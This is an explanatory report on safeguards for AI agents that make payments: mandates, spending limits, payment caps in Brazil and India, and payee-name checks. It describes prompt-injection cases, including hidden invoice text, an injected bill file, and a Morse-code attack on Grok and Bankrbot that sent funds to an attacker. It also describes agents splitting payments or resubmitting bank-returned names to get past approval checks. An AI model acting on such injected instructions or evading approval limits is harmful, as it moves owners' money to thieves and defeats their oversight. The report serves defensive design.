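The weak point is how policies combine. A payment needs to match only one policy to be approved, so the most permissive policy determines the outcome. Suppose the studio has a standing policy that allows 500 dollars per payment to nine listed addresses. For a trade fair, the owner adds a policy that allows 2,000 dollars per payment until the end of the month, and leaves its allowlist empty because the stallholders aren't known yet. In AESP, an empty allowlist permits every address. If hidden text in an invoice then leads the agent to request a payment of 1,900 dollars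 to a stranger, the engine approves it under the trade-fair policy if the budget allows. Requiring review of first payments doesn't help once the agent has bought anything at the fair, because check 6 looks for an earlier payment under the policy, not to that address.

Wang chose this design deliberately, because each policy grants a separate permission, such as paying one vendor up to 100 dollars in stablecoin. If all policies had to agree, a policy for the printer would block every payment to the paper merchant. The argument is sound for permissions, but the design leaves no way to write a prohibition. If an owner adds a stricter policy beside a looser one, the looser one still applies. To enforce a ceiling of 2,000 dollars on everything, the studio would have to put it into every policy or run a separate check first.

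Wang makes the owner responsible for not issuing broad policies and makes it somewhat harder to loosen them. Raising a budget, widening the agent's scope or clearing an allowlist requires a fingerprint or face scan on the owner's phone, while adding one address requires only an ordinary confirmation.

Wang has not reported any results on how well AESP works, but proposes a test. It would send the engine 1,000 unauthorised and 500 legitimate synthetic requests, and the target is to block at least 90% of the unauthorised ones automatically. About 950 of those break a written condition, so an engine without bugs should block roughly 95% by applying its rules. Reaching the target would confirm that the code follows those rules. The other 50 or so requests pass every individual check, for example while using up a day's budget in minutes, and are closer to what a careful attacker would try.

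### Mandates that other companies can check

The studio's rules are stored in its own software or at its bank. An online shop that receives an order from the studio's agent can't see them and has to rely on the agent's claim that the owner agreed. Signed mandates address this problem. A digital signature is a code computed from a text with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the text and that nobody has altered it since.

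Google's Agent Payments Protocol, known as AP2, uses two kinds of mandate, as AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out. A checkout mandate covers what the agent buys, and the merchant checks it. A payment mandate covers who gets how much, and the company that supplies the card or account details checks that one. (Articles about the first version describe "intent" and "cart" mandates, which version 0.2 has replaced.)

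A user who is present sees the finished purchase and signs for it. For an agent that buys alone, the user signs in advance:

1. The agent drafts the two mandates from what the user has asked for. They are "open", meaning that they state limits and not one particular purchase.
2. A separate program, the trusted surface, shows the drafts to the user. Like a policy engine, it has to be deterministic.
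3. The user approves, and the agent receives the signed mandates. They name the agent's own public key, so another program that copies them can't use them without the agent's secret key.
4. The agent finds something to buy, and the merchant signs the details of the checkout.
5. The agent fills in "closed" mandates for this purchase, signs them with its own key and sends them along with the open ones.
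6. The merchant and the payment companies verify the signatures and test the purchase against the user's limits. Each side returns a signed receipt.

In an example in AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the user allows the agent to spend up to 200 dollars at one merchant, and the agent spends 199. The permission expires after an hour, following AP2's advice to choose the earliest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task.

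An AP2 payment mandate can limit eight things: the payee, the amount of one payment, the total budget, how often the agent may pay, the date, the card or account, the company that initiates the payment, and the checkout to which the payment belongs. None of these limits covers the purpose of the payment. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* comes closer because it also lets the user limit the items. A user can specify white A4 paper, but can't specify that the agent should buy it only if supplies are running low.

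A firm may define further types of limit. AP2's *Agent Authorization* requires anyone who checks a mandate to treat an unfamiliar limit as failed. If the studio invents a limit that a shop's software can't interpret, the purchase fails, and the shop can ask the user directly instead. The printed banking rules lack this kind of default.

A more ordinary risk is confusing dollars with cents. The amount limit is supposed to be a whole number of cents, so the worked example in the AP2 document uses 20,000 for 200 dollars. But a shorter example in the same document sets the maximum at 100.50, which looks like dollars. If a developer follows the shorter example and the payment company counts in cents, the limit will be about one dollar. It is worse if the developer writes the limit in cents and the payment company reads it as dollars, because a 200-dollar limit then becomes 20,000 dollars.

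Cancelling a mandate early is also less certain than letting it expire. *SD-JWT VC* (2024), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, makes revocation optional in the credential format that AP2 uses. A company that doesn't check a mandate's status will accept it until the expiry date, even if the user has changed their mind. Acharya proposes a public register of cancelled permissions on a blockchain, which helps only if the party accepting the payment checks it. Goodwin recommends that a cancellation take effect before the next transaction executes.

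AP2 would not currently suit the studio's 480-dollar invoice, because the protocol is designed for merchants that sign a checkout and the printer emails a PDF. Support for real-time bank transfers is planned, according to AP2's documentation.

### Verifiable Intent and the card networks' rules

In March 2026, Mastercard released a similar design with Google called *Verifiable Intent (VI)*, a version 0.1 draft that chains together three signed layers. In the first, the card issuer links a consumer to a card. This link lasts about a year, according to the reference site Legal Context Protocol. In the second, the consumer signs the limits. The third ties the agent's action to those limits. The limits a consumer can set, as listed in an IETF draft by an outside contributor, cover merchants, items, payees, amounts, budgets and how often the agent may pay, but again not purpose.

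Verifiable Intent shows each company only the parts of the record it needs. Mobile ID World's *Mastercard and Google Put Passkeys at the Heart of AI Payments* reports that no single participant sees all of it. This protects the consumer's privacy, but it also means somebody has to reassemble the record if a purchase is disputed.

AP2 and Verifiable Intent are technical formats that a company can choose to adopt. The card networks can make demands on everyone who uses their cards, and in 2026 Visa did so for companies whose agents place orders for users. According to Goodwin, such a provider must:

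- register with Visa;
- verify and authenticate the user's instruction;
- enforce transaction controls that match what the user delegated;
- keep records, including the details of each transaction.

In this report's terms, Visa expects a provider to have a mandate, policy rules that follow from it, and a log. Making the rules follow from the mandate is the most demanding duty, because the provider must answer for how it translates the instruction into rules. A provider that records "office supplies under 200 dollars" but enforces only the 200-dollar limit would have trouble claiming that its controls match the delegation. Goodwin expects compliance to protect providers from Visa's fines, but not from customers who claim that the agent exceeded its authority.

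A shop also needs to know which agent it is dealing with. The German trade publication etailment explains that Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, helps merchants tell legitimate agents from other bots. In September 2026 Visa, Mastercard and Ant International announced that they would work on shared vetting, so that an agent that passes one network's checks could more easily gain access to the others. The announcement gives no technical specification or timetable and doesn't cover who pays for a mistaken purchase.

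### What the signature proves

A valid signature on a mandate proves that someone with the right key approved its exact text. In one AP2 model, the user signs with a credential from an issuer, such as a digital payment card on a phone. In another, the trusted agent provider model, the company behind the agent shows the mandate to the user and then signs it itself. That signature proves that the company vouches for the user's consent, so a shop that relies on it has to trust the company's screens and key storage.

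The agent's own signature shows that this agent made the purchase, and the verifier can confirm that it stays within the written limits. The shop and the payment companies can therefore enforce those limits even if the studio's own rules fail.

But neither the signatures nor the studio's own rules prove that the purchase is what the user wanted. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight within every stated limit but leaves the passenger one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The signatures for that ticket would all be valid. Similarly, if hidden text causes the studio's agent to order 199 dollars of unwanted flyers from a permitted merchant, and the mandate doesn't restrict the items, the purchase will look normal in the record.

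Mistakes can also arise before the owner signs. In AP2, the agent drafts the mandate, and the specification doesn't define how it should work out what the user wants. If the agent misunderstands "my usual suppliers", or a forged invoice has added a false supplier to the list, the owner's signature formally authorizes the mistake. The trusted surface prevents the agent from showing one text and obtaining a signature on another, but the owner may still miss a wrong name among nine if they don't read carefully.

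The signed record may count against the owner. Under AP2, the mandates and receipts can serve as evidence of what the user and each company saw if there is a dispute. *AP2 Mandates*, part of a related shopping standard called UCP, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business. A shop can use the mandate to show that a customer approved up to 200 dollars of goods from its catalogue. If the customer complains that the flyers served no purpose, the mandate has no field recording the purpose of the purchase to support the complaint.

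A narrower mandate leaves less room for this. If the owner signs a mandate for one invoice number, one account and exactly 480 dollars, the agent has almost nothing left to decide. But the owner first has to read the invoice, check the account and determine the amount, which is most of the work the agent was supposed to save.

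## Setting limits on amount and frequency

Limits on amount and frequency take much less work to write than a separate mandate for every invoice. The owner doesn't have to predict what will go wrong, and a policy engine can apply the limits with simple addition. If other controls fail, the limits cap the loss at an amount that depends on what they count.

### What each kind of limit bounds

A hard limit is an amount or number of payments above which the engine refuses a payment, whoever asks for it. The studio's limit of 2,000 dollars per bill stops a single large mistaken payment, but not a hundred payments of 480 dollars.

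To limit a running total, the engine needs a record of earlier payments. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent payments on blockchains, therefore separates limits on one transaction from rules that depend on history, such as rate limits and cumulative bounds.

A daily or monthly limit caps the total loss in that period. A limit per payee caps what one dishonest or mistaken supplier can receive, though an agent with nine suppliers can still lose nine times that amount. Limits on the number of payments matter most for tiny purchases. An agent stuck in a loop could buy the same ten-cent piece of data 5,000 times before it reached a 500-dollar limit, but a limit of 50 purchases a day would stop it at five dollars.

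A funded balance, such as a prepaid wallet, limits the loss to the amount in it until someone refills it. On a blockchain, the owner can set a similar limit while keeping the money in their own account. They do this by approving a token allowance, which is the maximum the agent may transfer out of that account.

### A fault that lasts a weekend

Suppose a fault on Friday evening makes the agent treat old invoices as new ones, and nobody notices until Monday evening, 72 hours later. If the only limits are 500 dollars a payment and five payments an hour, the agent can make 360 payments in that time, totaling 180,000 dollars.

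The table adds one limit at a time to the 500-dollar cap on each payment. It assumes that the account holds enough money and that the weekend falls within one month.

| Limit added to the 500-dollar cap | Most the fault can cost in 72 hours |
|---|---|
| None | The whole balance and any overdraft |
| Five payments an hour | 180,000 dollars |
| 1,000 dollars a month to each of nine suppliers | 9,000 dollars |
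| 1,000 dollars per calendar day | 4,000 dollars, because the 72 hours touch four dates |
| 2,000 dollars a month in total | 2,000 dollars |
| A separate wallet with 500 dollars and no refills | 500 dollars |

The monthly limit caps the loss at 2,000 dollars until the month ends, even if nobody is watching. Under the hourly limit, the loss would be only 2,500 dollars if the owner caught the fault after an hour, but it keeps growing until someone notices. A business that relies on hourly limits therefore also needs someone watching at weekends. The limit per supplier works only if the agent can't add suppliers.

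A low monthly limit can also block genuine bills. If the studio's bills normally come to 1,600 dollars a month, a 2,000-dollar limit leaves only 400 dollars extra for a busy month. If the fault occurs on the first of the month, the agent can use up the whole budget in under an hour, and the engine then refuses every genuine bill until the next month. The studio then faces late fees and a printer who stops work, in addition to the 2,000 dollars.

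### Why a midnight reset doubles the limit

A daily limit usually resets at midnight. An agent with a limit of 1,000 dollars a day can therefore spend 1,000 dollars at 23:58 and another 1,000 at 00:01 without breaking a rule. An attacker who knows when the limit resets can arrange this.

A rolling window fixes this problem. Before each payment, the engine adds up what the agent has spent in the preceding 24 hours. At 00:01 that total is still 1,000 dollars, so the engine refuses the second batch until 23:58 the next evening. The engine has to record the time of every payment, and the owner can no longer assume a full budget is available each morning, but these are small drawbacks.

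Wang's AESP applies its daily and weekly limits to rolling periods and its monthly limit to calendar months. An agent can therefore spend up to twice the monthly limit around the end of a month, unless the weekly limit is low enough to prevent it. With limits of 2,000 dollars a month and 700 dollars a week, the agent can't spend more than 700 dollars in any seven days, even if they span two months.

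A rolling window doesn't slow the spending, however. Wang concedes that an attacker can wait for the permitted hours to begin and then use up the day's remaining budget within seconds. The studio's limit of five payments an hour wouldn't help, because two payments of 500 dollars are enough to spend 1,000. Only a limit of one payment an hour would leave the owner time to react, and that would also delay a normal Friday run of four or five bills.

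### Large payments split into small ones

If a $1,500 bill needs the owner's approval, an agent can avoid the wait by making three payments of $500. It might do this even when it isn't under attack, because splitting the bill is an obvious way to get it paid.

A running total catches the split only if it adds up the right payments. Grouping payments by invoice number is unreliable because the agent fills in that field and could write "1204-A" and "1204-B". Grouping them by the payee's account number works better. With a limit of 1,000 dollars a month per supplier, the engine refuses the third payment. A fraudster with several accounts can get around that limit, but not a limit on total payments to all suppliers.

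Theft in small amounts over a long period is harder to stop. An extra 50 dollars a week adds up to 2,600 dollars a year but may never reach a weekly or monthly limit, so someone has to compare the payments with what the studio ordered.

Splitting a payment also doesn't prove bad intent. UPI, India's instant-payment system, raised its limits for some merchant payments in September 2025. Paytm's *UPI Limits Get a Big Boost* (2025), a post by a payment company, presents the change as sparing customers the need to split large payments. If honest customers routinely split payments to stay under a limit, a rule that treats every split as fraud will mostly catch them.

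### Several agents drawing on one budget

Suppose the studio uses one agent for suppliers and another for office purchases, and they share a daily budget with 500 dollars left. Both request 480 dollars at the same moment. The engine checks the budget for the supplier payment and finds 500 dollars available. Before recording that payment, it checks the budget for the office purchase and again finds 500 dollars. It allows both, and the agents overspend the budget by 460 dollars.

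To prevent this, the engine has to check the budget and set the money aside in a single step, with no other request processed in between. This step is called a reservation. Once the engine has reserved 480 dollars for the printer, only 20 dollars remain, so the office agent's request fails.

The engine also needs a rule for releasing reservations. In AESP, the reservation becomes a debit when the engine hands over a signed payment, and the engine releases the money only if the signing fails. If a signed payment hasn't appeared on the blockchain, the engine doesn't release the money, because the agent could still send the payment later. Similarly, if a bank's reply gets lost, it makes sense to keep the money reserved until the bank confirms that it didn't execute the order, even if that delays payment of a genuine bill.

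An agent can also send the same payment twice if the reply to its first order is lost. A reservation doesn't prevent this if the budget has room for both payments. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same when the agent retries. If a second order has the same key, the engine returns the original result without paying again.

Agents can also create other agents. If each new agent came with its own 500-dollar budget, an agent could increase the amount it can spend by creating more of them. Wang's design draws a sub-agent's limits from its parent's remaining budget and debits every payment from both, so the group's total spending can't exceed the top agent's budget.

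These methods work only where one engine checks all the payments. If the studio's agent has a wallet, a card token and permission to pay from the bank account, and a different company applies a monthly limit of 2,000 dollars to each, the agent can spend 6,000 dollars a month without any of the companies seeing anything wrong.

### The APEX experiment

*APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, April 2026) measures the effect of spending limits in a simulation. A test script acts as an agent buying data from a paid web service. The service charges 10 dollars, and the script pays through a simulated UPI and receives a signed token that it can exchange for the data once. The policy engine refuses any payment above 10 dollars and any that would take the day's total above 100 dollars.

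The researchers compared free access, payment without spending limits and payment with them. Under each arrangement they ran six scenarios twice. The spending figures are consistent with the totals for a single run:

| Scenario | Spent without limits | Spent with limits | Requests that succeeded with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal purchases | $200 | $100 | 50% |
| Attempted overspending | $150 | $100 | 66.7% |
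| Reuse of a spent token | $100 | $100 | 0% |
| Invalid token | $0 | $0 | 0% |
| Token used after a short delay | $50 | $50 | 100% |
| Repeated payment order | $50 | $50 | 100% |
| All six | $550 | $400 | 52.8% |

The paper's headline result is that the limits reduced spending by 150 dollars, or 27.3%, but 100 dollars of that came from blocking normal purchases. The script tried to buy 20 items at 10 dollars each with a budget of 100 dollars, so the engine blocked half of them. The other 50 dollars came from the overspending scenario, where the script tried to buy 15 items.

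The spending limits did not help against the two attacks on tokens. The service's separate token check blocked all 20 reused tokens and all 20 invalid ones, with or without the limits. The per-payment limit of 10 dollars never blocked anything either, because every item cost exactly 10 dollars.

The 52.8% that the paper's abstract calls the success rate for legitimate requests is the plain average of the six percentages in the last column. Two of those are for attacks, where 0% is the best possible result. Without spending limits, the same average is only 66.7%. The 50% for normal purchases is a better measure of how often a limit interferes with legitimate purchases, though it reflects a budget that the researchers set at half the planned spending.

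The fall in spending depends on the same choice. With the same engine, if the script had tried to buy 40 items instead of 20 in the normal scenario, spending without limits would have been 750 dollars and the fall would have been 47%.

A budget can reduce spending without reducing harm, because it blocks every purchase after it runs out, whether fraudulent or genuine. Suppose two of the 20 normal purchases are fraudulent. If they come third and seventh, the agent pays for both before it reaches 100 dollars, so the limit halves spending without reducing the fraud loss. If the order is random, the limit blocks an average of one fraudulent purchase and nine of the 18 genuine ones. To measure protection, an experiment would have to label each request as harmful or legitimate and report the harmful dollars paid separately from the legitimate dollars refused, which APEX doesn't do.

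APEX shows that a simple engine can hold a script to its daily budget. The engine calculates the total by day, so a script could probably spend one day's budget just before midnight and the next day's just after. As the paper describes it, the engine checks the budget before the settlement transaction and counts only completed payments, so two simultaneous requests might both pass even if together they exceed the budget. The paper acknowledges that its single-server setup doesn't reproduce the contention of a larger system.

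### Brazil's caps on ordinary payments

Regulators have also limited ordinary payments. In August 2021, Brazil's central bank announced a night-time limit on Pix, its instant-payment system, after a rise in robberies and kidnappings in which criminals took money through the system. Individuals could transfer at most 1,000 reais between 8 pm and 6 am, according to Wellton Máximo of the news agency Agência Brasil. The limit also covered debit cards and older kinds of bank transfer.

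The resolution from Banco Central do Brasil applies the limit of 1,000 reais to the total transferred from each account, so a robber can't get around it by splitting the transfer. The bank also ended instant limit increases, which a robber could have forced the victim to make. Increases to an AI agent's limits need the same delay, since a fraudster who has deceived the owner can ask for a higher limit as easily as for a payment.

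No published comparison of losses before and after the night-time limit seems to isolate its effect. A fall in night-time losses would be hard to interpret, because robbers could rob people during the day instead or hold a victim until 6 am. Banco Central do Brasil has since revised its rules on Pix amounts, including through *Instrução Normativa BCB 746* (2026), so the 2021 details may have changed.

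A newer Brazilian rule is more relevant to newly connected agents. It limits Pix payments from a device the customer hasn't registered to 200 reais each and 1,000 reais a day, according to A Gazeta do Acre's *BC faz ajustes nas regras do Pix* (2024). This limits the loss if a criminal steals the customer's password but not their phone.

In September 2025 Brazil's central bank capped transfers at 15,000 reais each for financial institutions that connect to its network through outside technology providers. According to Banco Central do Brasil's *Forum Pix* (2025), an institution can be exempted from the cap on Pix if its provider has completed the central bank's accreditation and an independent auditor confirms certain safeguards. For example, the institution must not share the secret keys that sign its Pix messages with the provider, and it must check the integrity of transactions before signing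 them. The limit thus stays low until the institution demonstrates its security, and a bank could treat AI agents in the same way.

The cap limits the size of each transfer but not the total. An attacker who controlled a provider's systems could still take a million reais, but would need 67 transfers instead of one, which gives a monitoring system more chances to detect the theft. As with the night-time limit, there appear to be no public measurements of the cap's effect on losses.

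The two versions of the cap also treat a transfer of exactly 15,000 reais differently. Pix allows transfers up to and including that amount, whereas Banco Central do Brasil's *Informe STR 020/2025* (2025) forbids ordinary bank transfers of 15,000 reais or more. Anyone who writes limits for an agent has to specify whether a payment equal to the limit is allowed, because round amounts are common on invoices.

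### India's limits on delegated payments

In India, UPI Circle allows an account holder to let another person pay from the account without the holder's approval each time. These payments have their own limits, which NPCI's *RBI Governor Launches Key Digital Payment Initiatives at Global Fintech Festival 2024* (2024), a release from the company that operates UPI, lists as 5,000 rupees per payment and 15,000 rupees a month, or about 53 and 158 dollars. If the account holder completes each payment with a PIN, the usual, much higher UPI limits apply.

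In October 2025 NPCI extended the scheme to connected devices and software (Bar and Bench, *UPI on Internet of Things*). Khaitan & Co's *Enabling Agentic Payments on UPI Rails* (2025) gives the same two amounts for each device or program. It adds that they may pay only merchants within India and may spend no more than 5,000 rupees in the first 24 hours of a new delegation. If a fraudster tricks someone into connecting a rogue program, the victim has a day to notice before the remaining 10,000 rupees of the month's limit become available.

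Several delegations, or one that lasts for years, can add up to more than these amounts. An account holder may authorise up to five devices or programs, which together could spend 75,000 rupees a month unless the bank or app sets a lower total. Outlook Money's *BHIM rolls out delegated UPI payments with spending caps and long validity* reports that one app allows delegations between people to last up to five years. If nobody checks the payments, such a delegation could spend 900,000 rupees, or about 9,500 dollars, at 15,000 rupees a month.

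Reserve Pay, another UPI feature, works like a funded balance. The customer blocks a sum in their own account, and a merchant can draw on it several times. Banks currently let customers block up to 10,000 rupees for up to 90 days, according to Republic World's *Government Reportedly Plans to Introduce Agentic AI-Powered Payments on UPI*, which draws on Reuters.

NPCI planned to build on both features for AI agents. Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026), citing five unnamed people, reports that NPCI postponed the September launch while it waits for clearance from the central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI). The limits on delegated payments therefore haven't yet had a large-scale trial with AI agents.

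The RBI is also considering broader rules. *RBI looks to arm customers with a 'stop switch' for digital payments* (Panda, 2026) describes a draft that would let customers set limits per transaction, per payee and per day, plus one daily limit across all of a bank's digital channels. That last limit would close the gap between channels, though only within one bank. The bank would also have to cap total transfers for the first 24 hours after a customer activates a channel, and the customer couldn't change that cap during that time. The draft is open for comment until 14 December.

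### Smaller losses or fewer cases

When a country introduces limits, fraud can become less costly per case without becoming less common. The reverse is possible too. The RBI published figures for reported payment fraud in a discussion paper in April 2026. Dividing the value by the number of cases gives the average loss:

| Year | Reported cases | Total value (billion rupees) | Average loss per case (rupees) |
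|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 260,000 | 5.5 | 21,000 |
| 2022 | 690,000 | 22.9 | 33,000 |
| 2023 | 1,310,000 | 74.7 | 57,000 |
| 2024 | 2,400,000 | 228.5 | 95,000 |
| 2025 | 2,800,000 | 229.3 | 82,000 |

From 2024 to 2025 the average loss fell by 14%, but the number of cases rose by 17%, so the total hardly moved. The lower average alone doesn't show that controls had started to work. Nothing in the figures links either change to limits, and they cover many kinds of payment besides UPI.

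A limit per payment can increase the number of reported cases and lower the average loss per case without protecting anyone. If a fraudster who used to take 20,000 rupees at once now takes 5,000 four times, and the victim reports each payment, the number of cases quadruples and the average loss per case falls by 75%, but the victim still loses 20,000 rupees. This would be visible in total losses per victim but not in a count of fraudulent payments.

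Indian data suggest that limits would save the most on large payments. Payments above 10,000 rupees make up about 45% of reported fraud cases but 98.5% of the value, according to Bajaj Broking's *Digital Fraud Cases on the Rise*. The 5,000-rupee limit on delegated payments keeps each one in the range where fraud is common but the losses are small. Applying such a limit to all payments would not necessarily prevent 98.5% of the losses, because fraudsters could take several smaller payments from each victim. For delegated payments, the monthly limit of 15,000 rupees restricts how much they can take this way. It does not reduce the number of attempts, but it holds the loss through each delegation to less than a fifth of the 2025 average.

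## Checking who will receive the money

A monthly limit of 2,000 dollars caps the studio's loss, but it doesn't affect whether the printer or a thief gets the money. The studio also needs payee checks, which test who will receive a payment.

Ordinary payment fraud shows why payee checks matter. In business email compromise, a fraudster takes over or imitates a company's email account and persuades someone to pay into the wrong bank account. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) puts the 2025 losses from this fraud at 3 billion dollars, second only to investment fraud at 8.6 billion. Most of the money lost to business email compromise was sent by wire transfer, according to CyberScoop, and wire transfers are hard to recover. The FBI's categories don't separate payments by AI agents from payments by people.

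### Five checks and the data they need

| Check | Data it needs | What the agent must not supply or alter |
|---|---|---|
| Is the payee on the allowlist? | The owner's list of suppliers and account numbers | The list |
| Is the payee new? | The date the owner approved the account | The date, or the record of earlier payments |
| Does the account name match? | The supplier's name from the owner's records, and an answer from the payee's bank | The name and the answer |
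| Do sanctions or fraud records mention the payee? | Current sanctions lists and the bank's fraud data | The screening result |
| Have the bank details changed? | The account number the owner last verified | That number, and the phone number for confirming a new one |

Agents often supply more of the payment details than they should. The payment agent in *Banking Done Right* (2025), which describes an AI system for retail banking, extracts the recipient's name, bank and account number, the amount and the reference from the conversation. This is fine when the customer dictates the details. But if an agent takes both the name and the account number from a forged invoice, a name check only confirms that the name matches the forger's account.

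It is safer for the agent to choose a payee, such as "the printer", from the owner's list and for the policy engine to fill in the account number. The agent should still pass on the account number from the invoice so the engine can compare the two numbers.

### What an allowlist stops

*NOMOS* (2026) describes a prompt injection from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks for AI agents. A user asks the agent to pay a December bill, but the bill file contains a message made to look like it came from the user, asking for a transfer to an unknown account. The agent follows these instructions and orders a payment of 50. A rule outside the model blocks the order because the user hasn't named the recipient and the user's account has never paid them.

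The same rule blocks an attack in which the agent orders a transfer of zero dollars with the user's private data in the subject line. It blocks the order because the recipient is unknown, whatever the subject line contains, so disguising the data wouldn't help the attacker. But it lets the data through if the recipient is already in the payment history.

Payment history is a weaker basis than a list the owner has written, since it includes any fraudster who has already received a payment.

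Agents have also sent real money to strangers. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an attack on Grok, xAI's chatbot. The attacker sent Grok's crypto wallet a digital membership token that raised its permissions, then got Grok to decode a Morse-code message and pass the hidden instruction to Bankrbot, a bot with access to a wallet. Bankrbot sent the attacker tokens worth about 150,000 dollars. An allowlist that the engine enforces would have blocked this payment however the attacker persuaded the agent. It would also have stopped the trading agent from sending about 450,000 dollars to a stranger who had asked for about 320 dollars.

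An outsider might use a trick like the membership token to extend an agent's allowlist, though. To prevent this, the paper proposes registering the list in advance, so that any change requires a new registration and can't be made unnoticed in the middle of a task.

### Adding a payee

The studio will take on new suppliers, so the list has to grow. Requiring the owner to add them through a login the agent lacks isn't enough if the owner simply copies the account number from a forged invoice. For a new courier, a safer procedure would be:

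1. The agent proposes the courier and attaches the document in which it found the bank details.
2. The engine looks for the same account number under another name, and for existing suppliers with similar names.
3. The owner phones the courier on a number that didn't come from that document and asks them to read out their account number. (If the owner reads it out instead, a busy person at the other end may just say yes.)
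4. The owner adds the courier to the list.
5. The bank alerts the owner's phone, and a waiting period begins.
6. The owner confirms the first payment. After that the agent can pay the courier within the usual limits.

During a waiting period, the engine refuses payments to the new payee or allows only small ones. This gives the owner time to notice a payee they didn't add, such as one added by someone who stole their login. The length of the waiting period should depend on when someone will check. If a thief adds a payee at 6 pm on Friday, a 24-hour wait ends on Saturday evening, before an owner who reads alerts at work has seen the alert. A wait of two working days would last until Tuesday evening.

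The wait causes few problems if the owner adds suppliers when hiring them. If a courier allows 30 days for payment, two days of checks won't make the payment late. But if a plumber wants to be paid on the spot, the owner may have to use a card.

Waiting protects an owner much less if a fraudster has deceived them. The owner expects the new payee, so the alert looks normal, and the delay helps only if they have second thoughts or hear from the real supplier in the meantime.

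Some firms first send one dollar and ask the payee to confirm that it arrived. This catches a mistyped account number but not fraud, because a fraudster will also confirm the payment. The agent also mustn't treat the payee as known because of this test payment, or it could send a stranger one dollar on Monday and 480 dollars on Tuesday without the checks for a new payee.

### How banks match names to accounts

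In much of Europe, a payer can now find out before paying whether the payee's name belongs to the account number. The UK service is Confirmation of Payee. The country's payments regulator ordered the six largest banking groups to introduce it in 2019, and it now covers more than 99% of Faster Payments, according to the Payment Systems Regulator. The EU equivalent, Verification of Payee, has been compulsory for euro-area banks since 9 October 2025. It works as follows, as Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) explains:

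1. The payer enters the payee's name and IBAN, the international form of an account number.
2. The payer's bank sends both to the payee's bank.
3. The payee's bank compares the name with its own records for that account.
4. It answers "match", "close match", "no match" or "verification not possible".
5. The payer sees the result and decides whether to go ahead.

If the name is a close match, the payer sees the name on the account. If it doesn't match, the bank must warn the payer that the money may go to an account that doesn't belong to the intended payee, according to the Euro Banking Association's *Key Challenges for VOP Matching Checks* (2025). The UK service gives a similar set of results. The Payments Association, a trade body, lists timeouts, customers who have opted out and non-existent accounts as reasons for the UK service's "unavailable" result.

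The scheme sets only minimum rules, and banks decide for themselves what counts as a close match. PKO Bank Polski's *Safer euro payments* (2026) lists differences in punctuation, word order or legal form as examples, but Deutsche Bank's *Verification of Payee go-live* (2026) warns that writing "Ltd." for "Limited" can sometimes result in no match.

Many genuine payments therefore fail to match. In the first weeks of checks in Luxembourg, 60% of transfers matched, 19% were close matches, 14% didn't match and 7% couldn't be verified, according to ABBL's *Verification of Payee successfully implemented across Luxembourg’s financial sector* (2025). ABBL, the country's bankers' association, says the results depend largely on how accurately customers record their payees. Fraud can explain only a tiny part of the other 40%. Some of the failures were also temporary. The payment company Swan reports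 that nearly 19% of its checks in Italy weren't possible in the first week, but the share fell by almost nine percentage points within a month.

Under the EU rules, banks check the payee before each transfer, while UK banks check only when the customer sets up a payee or changes its account details, so later payments to the same account get no new warning. Neither check covers the studio, which pays in dollars from a US account, but a studio in Luxembourg or London could build its rules around them.

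### What an agent should do with a close match

The EU procedure relies on a person to read the result. A person who entered "Northgate Print Ltd" and sees "Northgate Print Limited" will sensibly continue with the payment. An agent might do the same, but it might also accept "Northgate Print LLP", which is a different legal entity and could belong to someone else.

A close match creates a less obvious problem, because the bank returns the account holder's name. An agent trying to finish its task can copy that name and resubmit the order. The second check then returns a full match, and nothing in the log looks odd any more. This doesn't require bad intent, since developers usually want an agent to correct a field after an error message.

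Firms already automate these decisions in different ways. According to Convera's *Verification of Payee (VoP)*, the payment company applies the check to euro payments that customers submit in files from June 2026. A payment proceeds automatically if the name is a close match or can't be checked, and is held only if the name doesn't match. Deutsche Bank sees growing demand for a stricter model in which only full matches go through automatically and the customer has to resubmit and authorise the rest.

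Convera's approach is convenient for a company paying suppliers it has already vetted. It is too loose for an agent that may have picked up the account from an email. A reasonable rule for agents would be:

| Result | Account the owner has already verified | New or changed account |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Allow, if the other rules do | Escalate anyway |
| Close match | Escalate once, showing both names; allow later payments if the owner accepts the returned name and it stays the same | Escalate, showing both names |
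| No match | Hold until the owner has checked with the supplier | Deny until the owner has checked with the supplier |
| Not possible | Retry, then allow if an earlier check of this account matched; otherwise escalate | Retry, then escalate |

The engine should run the check itself, with the name from the owner's records, and keep the first result. If the agent changes the name and tries again, that counts as a new payee. The engine also has to limit attempts, because an agent could otherwise guess names until one matched.

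At Luxembourg's early rates, a studio with twelve bills a month would get two or three close matches a month. An owner who had to approve the same harmless difference every month, such as an "Ltd" in the name, would learn to stop reading the warnings, so the rule saves the accepted name. With nine suppliers, the owner would perhaps have to approve two names, once each.

EU law lets businesses opt out of payee name checks for orders they submit as a package, and most did. In January 2026, customers had opted out for 80% of the ordinary euro transfer files that Deutsche Bank received through EBICS, a common business banking channel, and for 67% of the instant ones. An agent at such a business could avoid the name check by sending two bills together. The business should opt back in and prevent the agent from changing that setting. Under the German version of EBICS, it then has to accept or reject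 the whole file after seeing the results, so one doubtful supplier can delay payment to all the others in the file.

### Effects on fraud and on misdirected payments

All the measurements come from ordinary payments. The most careful are in the Payment Systems Regulator's *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022). For the Netherlands, PYMNTS's *SurePay, SEPAmail.eu and StreamMind Target Cross-Border Payments Fraud* quotes the chief executive of SurePay, which isn't a neutral source because it sells the Dutch check. *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service*, by Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, reports a survey from February 2026. The bank isn't neutral either, because it provides the service to other institutions.

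| Country | Finding | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| UK, scams | Value down by 10% to 17% in comparisons ending between Q3 2021 and Q1 2022; no discernible effect by Q2 2022 | Regulator |
| UK, misdirected payments | Value down by 35% in the first full year | Regulator |
| Netherlands | 81% fewer reported scams and 67% fewer misdirected payments since 2017 | **Seller of the service** |
| Latvia | Half of those who had noticed the check said it had helped prevent incorrect transfers | **Provider of the service**, from a survey |

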